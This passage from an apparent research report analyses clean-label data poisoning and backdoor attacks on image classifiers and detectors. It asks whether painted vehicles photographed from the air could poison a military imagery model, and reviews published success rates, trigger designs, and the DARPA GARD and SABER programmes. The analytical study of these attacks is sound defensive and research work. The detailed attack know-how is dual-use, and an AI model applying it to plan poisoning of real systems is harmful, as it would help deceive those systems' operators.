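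Two of the columns with false labels compare pasted pictures with real photographs. When the victim retrained all the layers, pasting a picture of sunglasses into the training files gave 17.3% success against people wearing real sunglasses, while photographs of real sunglasses gave 99.5%. For the phone, the figures were 1.2% and 56.4%. A model that learns one fixed pasted picture apparently doesn't recognise the object under other lighting and at other angles. These results are evidence against using a simulated trigger as a stand-in for a real one. They also suggest that painted objects might have an advantage over edited files, because the photographs would show the natural variation that pasting leaves out.

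### Photographs of the real thing, correctly labelled

The first column of results is the most relevant to the lorries. For faces, the attacker adds unedited, correctly labelled photographs of the target person wearing the trigger. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to staging a scene and letting the other side photograph it, and it never worked. For animals, the team had no photographs of koalas with tennis balls, so they pasted the trigger into the image files, which gave 0.1% at best.

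In the 2024 version, the same attack scored 0% in four of five source-target pairs, but its two results for the fifth were 35.0% and 81.5%. Dao and colleagues attribute this to bias in the dataset. Such a bias might arise if, for instance, two people posed in the same room, which could lead the model to confuse them even without poisoning. Military archives could easily contain similar biases, since the same few bases appear in them repeatedly, but an attacker would have to know about the bias to exploit it.

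The usual failure has a fairly simple cause. A model adjusts its weights mostly in response to its mistakes. If P is the probability it gives to the correct label, then the standard loss is L = −log P, and the push on the model's raw score z for that label is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = 1 - P$$

Suppose a photograph shows the chief executive in sunglasses, and the model already gives the correct name a probability of 99%. The push from training on that photograph is only 0.01, so the model learns little about the sunglasses. If a photograph of the employee in sunglasses is falsely labelled with the chief executive's name, and the model gives that name a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99, or 99 times as strong.

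In *NARCISSUS*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) also measured how much correct labels weaken an attack, using CIFAR-10. They put a standard trigger pattern on 25 of the 50,000 training pictures. The attack succeeded 88.12% of the time when those pictures had false labels and 2.60% when they had correct ones. They found that simple triggers with correct labels work only if they appear on a very large share of the target class, such as 70%. For lorries, that would mean putting the same marking on most of the lorries in the other side's archive.

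An army that parked forty lorries under orange tarpaulins to teach the model that "a vehicle with an orange tarpaulin is a lorry" would therefore probably fail. But this baseline tests an ordinary object, whereas the paint pattern on the lorries comes from an optimisation program. The sunglasses were photographed but had no computed pattern, and the successful poisons used computed patterns that were added without being photographed. Neither result covers a painted lorry, which would have a computed pattern and be photographed.

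### What helps a painted poison in these results

Photographs of the launcher are scattered in feature space, and painting the lorries cannot reduce that scatter. Feature matching reduces only the distance between the average features of the two sets of images, but it still succeeded in 59.2% and 32.2% of animal tests when all layers were retrained.

An older attack by Saha and colleagues (2020) instead tries to match each poison to an individual trigger picture. Dao and colleagues tested it on the same animals with full retraining. It succeeded 1.1% of the time with the tennis ball and 0.1% with the phone, compared with 57.5% and 30.1% for feature matching. The two attacks also limited the visible change in different ways, which may account for some of the gap, but the gap is so large that the use of averages probably explains most of it.

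In this comparison, Dao and colleagues dropped the hard limit on each pixel's change because it left visible speckle on faces. They replaced it with a penalty for exceeding the limit, plus a version of the total variation penalty that designers of printed patterns use. The smoother poisons did about as well as the speckled ones. Gradient matching reached 74.2% with the tennis ball, against 75.3% under the hard limit, and 65.5% with the phone, against 61.5%. The runs also differed in how often the program retrained its surrogate models, but smoothness still doesn't seem to weaken a poison much, at least at the scale of single pixels.

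When the team increased the contrast of the perturbations, they could see the shape of sunglasses on one face, a beard on another, and several tennis balls on a koala. These broad shapes each cover many pixels, so a moderately blurred photograph would keep more of them than of random noise. That could help an attacker if the images are taken from a low drone, but a satellite image with about 220 pixels for the whole lorry would leave little room for any shape.

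### Patterns that a model learns under a correct label

Zeng and colleagues take a different route around the weak push of a correct label. Other attacks choose a trigger arbitrarily and then struggle to connect it with the target class. Their method, Narcissus, computes a trigger that already points into the class:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \sum_{(x,t)\in D_t} L\big(f_{sur}(x+\delta),\, t\big)$$

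D_t is a set of pictures from the target class t, and f_sur is a surrogate model. The program looks for one pattern δ that makes the surrogate more confident that each picture in the set belongs to t. If the class is lorries, the pattern strengthens the features the surrogate uses to recognise a lorry. The attacker adds the pattern to a few training pictures of lorries without changing their labels, and later adds it to a picture of something else.

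With ε at 16 during training, Narcissus reached 97.36% success on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned pictures out of 50,000, 99.89% on PubFig with three out of 12,454, and 85.81% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with 50 out of 100,000. The attacker tripled the strength of the trigger at test time, to 48 levels. At least the victim models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet used random crops and flips during training, which had cut the success of feature collision nearly in half in tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues. Narcissus probably withstands crops and flips better because all its poisons share one pattern and it doesn't target one exact picture.

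Narcissus also requires less of the attacker than most digital poisons. Zeng and colleagues assume the attacker has some pictures of the target class and public pictures of other things, but not the rest of the victim's training data. An army that wants to poison the class "lorry" has plenty of lorries to photograph.

There is much less physical evidence. Zeng and colleagues claim the first clean-label backdoor that works reliably in the physical world, and support this with a video. They describe putting the trigger on real objects without the threefold strengthening, because nobody can control the exact pixel values that a sensor records. They apparently did this at the test stage and still added the poisons to image files. Dao and colleagues say in the 2024 version of their paper that Narcissus gives too little detail about its physical attack to judge it. In the later version, they leave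 it out of their comparison because its attacker computes the trigger, while their own attacker starts with an ordinary object.

A painted version of Narcissus might use one pattern on the lorries in training and the same pattern on the launcher later. This would be a backdoor, so it would lose the main advantage of the forty lorries, which is that the launcher can keep its ordinary paint. If the pattern does concentrate the features of a lorry, it may also fool an unpoisoned model, in which case the army would not need to paint the lorries.

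The triggers contain a lot of fine, high-frequency detail, which a simple defence can detect. Zeng and colleagues avoided detection by passing the pattern, during optimisation, through a filter that keeps only coarse detail. A lens filters a pattern in much the same way, so a design that works under this limit is a better candidate for painting onto an object than one that doesn't.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, arrive at the opposite kind of pattern. They ask which fixed change of limited size stands out most from the normal variation of pictures, and measure this as

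$$S = \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\delta$$

Here α is the strength of the pattern δ, and Σ describes how pixel values vary together in ordinary pictures. Dividing by Σ in effect favours patterns that ordinary pictures hardly ever contain. Neighbouring pixels are nearly always alike, so under the team's assumptions the best pattern is a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide, in which neighbours always differ. It needs no surrogate model or optimisation. On CIFAR-10, changing 20 pictures by 10 levels gave 95.72% success.

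A camera would remove this checkerboard pattern before any other. It alternates in two directions at once, so it would lose even more contrast than the one-pixel stripes that WorldView-3 nearly erases. An attacker could paint bigger squares, but the pattern was designed to stand out from the ordinary variation in pictures, and bigger squares would stand out less.

This shows a conflict for which evasion research had offered only hints. A model easily learns fine, regular detail under a correct label because natural pictures contain so little of it, but lenses blur that detail and pixels average it away. The conflict is not absolute, since the poisons of Dao and colleagues contain broad shapes and the filtered version of Narcissus contains only coarse ones. Still, the most impressive results from very small numbers of digital poisons may be the least relevant to painted ones.

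### Does an evasion pattern also work as a poison?

Printed evasion patterns have fooled detectors from above, so photographs of them might also make good poisons. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl et al., 2021) seems to support this. Fowl and colleagues added ordinary evasion perturbations to images, kept the correct labels, and trained new models on them, which then did badly on clean images.

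Their explanation resembles feature collision on the scale of a whole class. If a perturbation gives pictures of frogs the features of aeroplanes, and the pictures keep the label "frog", a new network trained on them learns to associate aeroplane features with that label. It may then classify real aeroplanes as frogs. The army wants the same effect with lorries and launchers, so that a network classifies real launchers as lorries.

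Fowl and colleagues perturbed the whole training set because they wanted to make the data unlearnable, and a data owner can alter every picture. The model therefore had no clean pictures of aeroplanes to counteract the poison. By contrast, an army that modified forty lorries would leave almost all of the archive unchanged. Miao and colleagues' poison lost much of its effect when only a fifth of the pictures were clean.

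A simple count shows why the share matters. Let a launcher-like feature appear in k pictures of painted lorries and n pictures of real launchers. A model that looked only at this feature could do no better than give "lorry" the probability

$$P(\text{lorry}) = \frac{k}{k+n}$$

Painted lorries make up about 4% of the combined total when there are 40 of them and 1,000 launchers, but 80% when there are only 10 launchers. An attacker would therefore do best against a class that the other side has rarely photographed, such as new or secret weapons. However, real networks use many features, and the painted lorries differ from launchers in many other ways. A network can use those differences if all its layers are retrained, as Shafahi and colleagues showed in their test with a single poison.

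The evidence from adversarial training suggests the opposite. In this defence, developers compute evasion perturbations against a model during training and train it on the perturbed images with their correct labels, so it learns to classify them correctly despite the perturbation. Peng and colleagues used this method to double one network's accuracy against simulated radar reflectors.

If the other side trains its model on correctly labelled photographs of lorries painted in an evasion pattern, it is doing something very much like a small amount of adversarial training. Perhaps the most likely result is that the model gets better at recognising lorries in that paint. The pattern would then be less effective if the army later relied on it to hide its vehicles.

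The two findings are compatible because the training sets differ. Fowl and colleagues computed their perturbations once, against a fixed model, and applied them throughout the training set, so the false features predicted the labels most reliably. Adversarial training keeps computing new perturbations as the weights change, so no single perturbation becomes a reliable predictor. The painted lorries have a fixed pattern, as in the poisoning experiment, but most of the pictures around them are ordinary and still teach the true features. Training on them is therefore probably closer to weak adversarial training than to poisoning, unless somebody designed the paint to poison the model.

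A partial test would take little work, because Du and colleagues have already filmed printed patterns on real cars. Researchers could train one detector on some of those frames, with the cars correctly labelled, and another on the same number of frames of bare cars. Comparing the two would show whether training on the patterns makes a detector better or worse at finding cars, with and without the patterns. It would not show whether a pattern could make a model mistake one chosen type of vehicle for another.

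### How many poisons, and against which model

Dao and colleagues also separately varied the share of the target class that was poisoned and the size of the pixel change, which few studies of photographed triggers have done. The table shows the success of gradient matching with the tennis ball when the victim retrained all the layers.

| Share of the target class | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 | ε = 48 |
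|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 12.2% | 12.4% | 16.5% | 27.3% | 36.5% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% | 39.1% | 46.7% | 50.7% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 62.0% | 64.6% | 71.0% | 78.3% |
| 20% | 68.9% | 85.7% | 86.1% | 88.6% | 77.9% |
| 30% | 82.4% | 91.5% | 93.2% | 90.6% | 87.1% |

Making the change twelve times as strong roughly triples success, from 12.2% to 36.5% (top row), while using twelve times as many poisons raises it nearly sevenfold, to 82.4% (first column). At the highest shares of poisons, very strong changes reduce success somewhat. Dao and colleagues suspect that these changes add noise that interferes with the trigger's features.

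This is a disadvantage for someone painting objects, who can easily get high contrast on the ground because bold paint costs no more, but has little influence over the share of the archive. Forty photographs would make up 10% of a class of 400 pictures but only 1% of a class of 4,000, which is below the lowest share in the table. Repeated flights over the same field would raise the number, since each lorry can appear in many photographs, but would also give the analysts a reason to drop some of the near-duplicates.

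The table also shows that with 30% of the class poisoned, the attack still succeeded 82.4% of the time when it changed pixels by only 4 levels. A pattern that the camera has severely weakened might therefore work if enough pictures contain it. In that test, however, each pixel changed exactly as the program had chosen, whereas haze and a lens alter the pattern as well as weaken it.

A poisoning rate given as a share of the whole training set can look small even when an attack needs many pictures. Yang and colleagues report over 83% success on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 0.4% of the training set poisoned. That is 520 pictures, or about 40% of the target class if the classes are equal in size. On CIFAR-10, their 20 pictures were 0.4% of the target class.

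The attack nearly always failed when the attacker did not know the victim's architecture. Dao and colleagues made poisons on four networks, three convolutional and one small transformer (DeiT-tiny), and tested each set against all four. The poisons made up 20% of the target class.

| Victim's model | Poisons made on all four | Made on ResNet18 | Made on MobileNet | Made on VGG11 | Made on DeiT-tiny |
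|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 87.4% | 81.5% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| MobileNet | 88.5% | 0.4% | 86.5% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| VGG11 | 93.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-tiny | 37.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 21.5% |

Whenever the attacker used a single model with a different architecture from the victim's, the success rate was 2.4% or less. Poisons made on all four models together did better against each victim than poisons made only on the victim's own architecture. Dao and colleagues take this as a sign that the combined attack finds features that all architectures share. But the victim's architecture was always among the four, so the test does not show how the poisons would do against a fifth. Even when the attacker's models included the transformer, success rates against it reached only 21.5% and 37.2%, far below those for the other three. This matters because newer vision models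 are often transformers.

The earlier tests by Geiping and colleagues and by Schwarzschild and colleagues showed the same pattern, with less extreme results. Zeng and colleagues say Narcissus works remarkably well even when the surrogate differs from the victim model. They attribute this to the trigger's direction, which points towards the inside of the target class and so depends little on a particular network's decision boundaries. If they are right, a Narcissus-like pattern would be more useful than gradient matching to a physical attacker without access to the victim's model.

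The attacker also cannot know exactly how the target will look in the later photograph, and the mirrored-target test showed that this matters. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani et al., 2021) describes an attack that surrounds the target with poisons in feature space, keeping the target near their centre. One extension used several pictures of the same object from different angles to design the poisons. This made the attack work better on new pictures of that object without additional poisons.

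Of all the digital tests, this one deals most directly with a launcher that nobody has photographed yet. Dao and colleagues follow the same principle by using many photographs of the trigger. Both results suggest that an attacker should collect many views of the target before designing anything, and an army can photograph its own launcher as often as it likes. In both studies, however, the varied photographs were of the target or the trigger. Each poison was still a single file with its own perturbation, whereas one coat of paint has to work in every photograph of the lorry.

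### Poisoned training sets of overhead images

Few studies have examined backdoors in satellite and aerial images, and the published experiments edited image files. According to Dräger and colleagues, Brewer and colleagues were the first to study such backdoors in satellite images. Brewer and colleagues inserted a white square 25 pixels wide into the pictures, which greatly affected how the trained network classified scenes. At 30 cm per pixel, the square would correspond to a tarpaulin 7.5 metres wide. Anyone could lay one out, but a pasted square, unlike a real tarpaulin, has perfect edges and the same brightness in every picture. The sunglasses experiments suggest that a model trained on pasted triggers may not respond to physical ones.

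The experiments of Dräger and colleagues are even less informative about clean-label poisons, because their poisons mislead the model mainly through false labels, which clean-label poisons don't use.

No study appears to have put a computed pattern on physical objects, photographed them from the air, labelled the photographs correctly and trained a model on them. The nearest evidence comes from close-range pictures of faces and pets, in which the object covers far more pixels. Zeng and colleagues used face images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 in total, and partly attribute their high success on PubFig to the image size, because more pixels leave more freedom in designing the trigger. A lorry in the sharpest commercial satellite image covers less than half a per cent as many pixels.

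The model's task also matters. Dräger and colleagues also attacked models that label every pixel, but all the other poisons in these experiments attacked classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Software that searches aerial images usually has to find the vehicles first. Abbasi and colleagues point out that detection adds difficulties for both attackers and defenders, because the model also has to handle an object's position, scale and surroundings. Detectors are still vulnerable, since researchers have used small stickers to plant backdoors that make them miss or mislabel objects. Nobody seems to have tried this in images taken from above with a physical sticker and correct labels.

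## Reports from armed forces and government programmes

Armed forces have the vehicles, cameras and training data needed to test whether clean-label poisons built into physical objects survive aerial and satellite imaging. Researchers have not yet published such a test, and no armed force has said it has run one. The public record consists mainly of one improvised disguise, some remarks by officials, and documents from two American research programmes.

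### Tyres on the bombers at Engels

In 2023 car tyres appeared on Tu-95 bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base several hundred kilometres from Ukraine. A Maxar satellite photographed one bomber on 28 August with tyres on its wings and the top of its fuselage, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024). A blogger had posted satellite pictures by 3 September, and The Aviationist's *Satellite Imagery Shows Russian Tu-95 Bomber Covered With Car Tires* (2023) reported that at least one bomber was covered but gave no clear reason.

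At first, observers could see something dark on the aircraft but could not identify it. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* says that the tyres were recognisable only in later pictures. A car tyre is about 65 cm across, or two pixels in the sharpest commercial images, but a Tu-95 has roughly 300 square metres of wing, which fills more than 3,000 such pixels. Black rubber can therefore change the look of the aircraft even where no single tyre is visible.

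Outsiders offered several explanations for the tyres on Russian bombers. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian forces are using car tires to try and protect Tu-95 bombers* (2023) reported the view that the tyres shielded the aircraft against attack drones. Business Insider's *Russia is piling tires on top of its prized bombers, images show* (2023) suggested they might confuse Ukraine's Neptune cruise missiles. The Aviationist's *Some Of The Russian Tu-95s Covered With Car Tires Miss Engines* (2023) noted that some of the covered bombers had no engines, which would also fit a trial or a decoy.

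The War Zone argued that the tyres on bombers at Engels were meant to counter missiles, because Ukraine had begun using weapons with infrared seekers, some of which compare the scene ahead with stored pictures of targets. It also reported tyres on the outline of a bomber painted on the tarmac there. A painted bomber needs no shield, so whoever put tyres on it presumably expected an enemy to compare it with the real bombers from above. That doesn't explain why the real bombers had tyres.

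### An official's remark, and what the press made of it

On 13 September 2024, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, spoke at CSIS, a think tank in Washington. Central Command runs American military operations in the Middle East. According to the transcript, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (CSIS, 2024), she said that when a plane pictured from above has tyres on its wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

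Moore gave no error rate and named no model. She did not mention Russia or missiles either, although she almost certainly had the Russian bombers in mind. She was discussing software that sifts through large collections of imagery, and a model's difficulty with tyres does not establish why anyone laid them there. The War Zone therefore went too far with its headline that the US military "confirms" the tyres were meant to confuse missile seekers. An infrared seeker also responds to heat, which an ordinary satellite photograph does not record. Business Insider was slightly more careful, reporting that the tactic "can" confuse weapons, but Moore had not mentioned weapons either.

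Satellite photographs show the tyres on the aircraft, and one official has said that tyres hinder recognition. Nobody appears to have published a measurement, such as a detector's recognition rate for the same aircraft with and without tyres. The claim is plausible, since even random colours on a car's roof lowered a detector's scores in the digital tests by Du and colleagues. A fair test would also need a plain tarpaulin of the same size, to check whether the tyres do anything a simple covering would not.

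The tyres are encouraging for the painted lorries in one respect. They were a cheap change to an object's surface, made without an optimisation program, yet they were visible from orbit and reportedly affected how software identified the object. But the tyres covered thousands of pixels, whereas a lorry covers about 220, and they only had to make a plane harder to recognise, which is evasion. No report describes the tyres as an attempt at poisoning, or describes a model that learned a fault from pictures of them.

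### Labelling in a hurry

Moore used the tyres to argue for faster retraining. If developers update a model only twice a year, she said, an enemy who sees that the model has learned to cope with tyres can put something else on the wings the next day. She wanted the model's users to label new pictures themselves and send them for retraining.

This proposal matters more to a poisoner than the tyres do, because the enemy chooses what goes on the aircraft, a user labels the picture correctly, and the picture enters the training set. Pictures of the forty lorries would have to enter a training set the same way. Ordinary tyres would probably produce a model that recognises planes with tyres on them, much as adversarial training would. A computed pattern would be more likely to do harm, especially as users would have few other pictures of a new disguise and little time to question the paint.

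Moore was describing what was still only an aim, which Central Command was about to try out in an exercise called Desert Sentry. Five firms had been selected from about 100 applicants. The following month they would give their models to five groups of users, who would work without help from the firms' engineers and grade each model on ease of use. Moore mentions no check for tampered pictures in the exercise, though there may well be one, and she doesn't say who would review a user's labels before retraining.

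The painted bomber at Engels suggests an easier attack. If an analyst mistook it for a real aircraft and labelled it "bomber", the training set would contain a false label without anyone breaking into a computer. That would not be clean-label poisoning, and there is no report that it happened.

### GARD: patches and poisoned files

In February 2019, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). The programme aimed to build defences that work against broad classes of attack instead of one attack at a time (DARPA, 2019).

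Its best-known data on physical patches is *APRICOT* (2019), a collection of photographs of printed patches in real surroundings. *Segment and Complete* (2021) gives the count as 1,011 photographs of 60 patches. The patches were designed to make three detectors, all trained on a standard collection of everyday photographs, report objects that were not there. These are again evasion patches, and results from detectors of everyday objects are a poor guide to how detectors for aerial images would behave.

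DARPA released the collection in December 2021 with Armory, a software testbed in which researchers can run known attacks against their defences (DARPA, 2021). Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, published later, gives the detector's mean average precision on 20 development images of simulated scenes viewed from overhead. The defence was apparently JPEG compression.

| What the detector received | Attack | No patch | Patch | No patch, with defence | Patch, with defence |
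|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Adversarial Patch | 0.65 | 0.05 | Not given | Not given |
| Colour | Robust DPatch | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Colour and depth | Adversarial Patch | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Colour and depth | Robust DPatch | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The stronger patch nearly disabled the colour detector, raising false detections from 3.1 to 56.1 per image and the share of objects missed from 29% to 80%. The defence hardly helped. It made the colour-only detector slightly worse, with or without a patch. With depth (the distance from the camera to each point) added, the defence raised precision no more under attack than on clean images. Adding depth seemed to make both attacks less effective, which agrees with the idea that detectors using several kinds of data are harder to fool than those using one. Twenty rendered images are a small sample, though, and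 nobody printed these patches.

GARD also dealt with poisoning. Armory's *Poisoning*, a guide last updated in October 2022, lists four main attacks. Three of them keep the labels correct, including Witches' Brew, by Geiping and colleagues. All four alter data files, and the guide describes no version in which a camera photographs the poison.

The guide does include a measure that bears on oddly painted vehicles. A defender may use a filter to throw out suspicious training images. To find out whether the filter mostly throws out unusual ones, Armory splits each class C into two groups, typical and untypical, and computes

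$$\text{Filter bias} = \frac{f(C_1)}{|C_1|} - \frac{f(C_2)}{|C_2|}$$

where f counts the images that the filter removes from a group. Suppose it removes 30 of 100 unusual lorries and 20 of 1,000 ordinary ones. The bias is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. Such a filter might well catch the forty painted lorries, but it would also discard many harmless ones with tarpaulins or strange loads, and those are the examples Moore wanted her models to learn from.

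GARD was winding down by March 2024, when Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks. He said the Pentagon's central AI office had received some of the tools. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports his remarks but gives no figures for how well the defences work. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and none in 2025.

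### SABER: attacks in the field

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, DARPA's call for proposals of 12 March 2025, seeks teams to try to break AI systems the military might soon use. It says that most earlier attacks relied on "pristine control" of the training data or the input, which an enemy in the field would not have. It also lists viewing angle, light, weather and glare as limits on printed patches.

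On the same day, the programme's manager presented a diagram of eight places where an enemy could interfere with such a system (Bastian, 2025, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*). The first is "Manipulate environment to poison training data", which is what the army with the painted lorries is trying to do. DARPA therefore takes the idea seriously enough to list it, but the listing is not evidence that it works. The diagram has boxes for collecting, storing and curating data and for training and evaluating models, but none for labelling, which may be included in curation.

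DARPA's SABER exercises could supply some evidence. The call says they will include a working pipeline for retraining models. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says attackers might poison data by physical means as well as by hacking. Asked whether the defending team would definitely train on poisoned data, DARPA answered "no guarantees necessarily", but said it would test poisoned pipelines. The systems under attack are a ground vehicle and a small drone, and neither exercise involves satellites.

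Even a published result might reveal little about poisoning, because SABER scores the attacking team by

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. With equal weights and invented numbers, a patch that cuts a vehicle's speed to 60% of normal, with T and C both at 0.1, scores 3.75. A poison that cuts it to 30% but takes much longer, with T at 0.9, scores only 2.3. The measure favours quick attacks, which is reasonable for a nine-month exercise but puts poisoning at a disadvantage, because a poison takes effect only after somebody retrains a model. A single R for the whole team would also mix the effect of poisoning with those of hacking, jamming and patches.

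DARPA expected the 24-month programme to start in November 2025. In March 2026, Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) named Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems as two of the contractors. BAE Systems' contract is worth $3.9 million, according to the same magazine's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. No results seem to be public yet. Some may never be, because the programme is classified Secret and DARPA must approve any publication in advance.

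### No confirmed case

There appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone poisoning a military model through staged scenes. DARPA's programme web page, *SABER*, says more broadly that adversarial attacks of every kind "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". This doesn't quite contradict Moore, since nobody computed the arrangement of the tyres. But DARPA has some reason to stress the gap its programme is meant to fill, and a public web page would not mention a classified incident.

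How much the silence should count depends on the chance p that a real case would have become public. If A means that a case has occurred and S that none has been reported, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(\text{not } A \mid S)} = (1-p)\,\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)}$$

For a case to become public, the victim has to notice the fault, trace it to the training pictures and then admit it. The fault is hard to notice because a misclassified launcher looks like an ordinary mistake. If the chances of the three steps are 30%, 30% and 20%, a case has a 1.8% chance of becoming public this way. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that a case had occurred should then lower that estimate only to about 9.8% after finding no public report. The attacker has no reason to disclose the poison either, since it is useful only while the other side trusts its model.

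A weakness of staged scenes, compared with hacking, is that anyone with a satellite picture can see them. A blogger was posting pictures of the tyres within a week of the Maxar photograph. Forty lorries in strange paint might attract the same attention, but observers would probably argue about drones and missiles.
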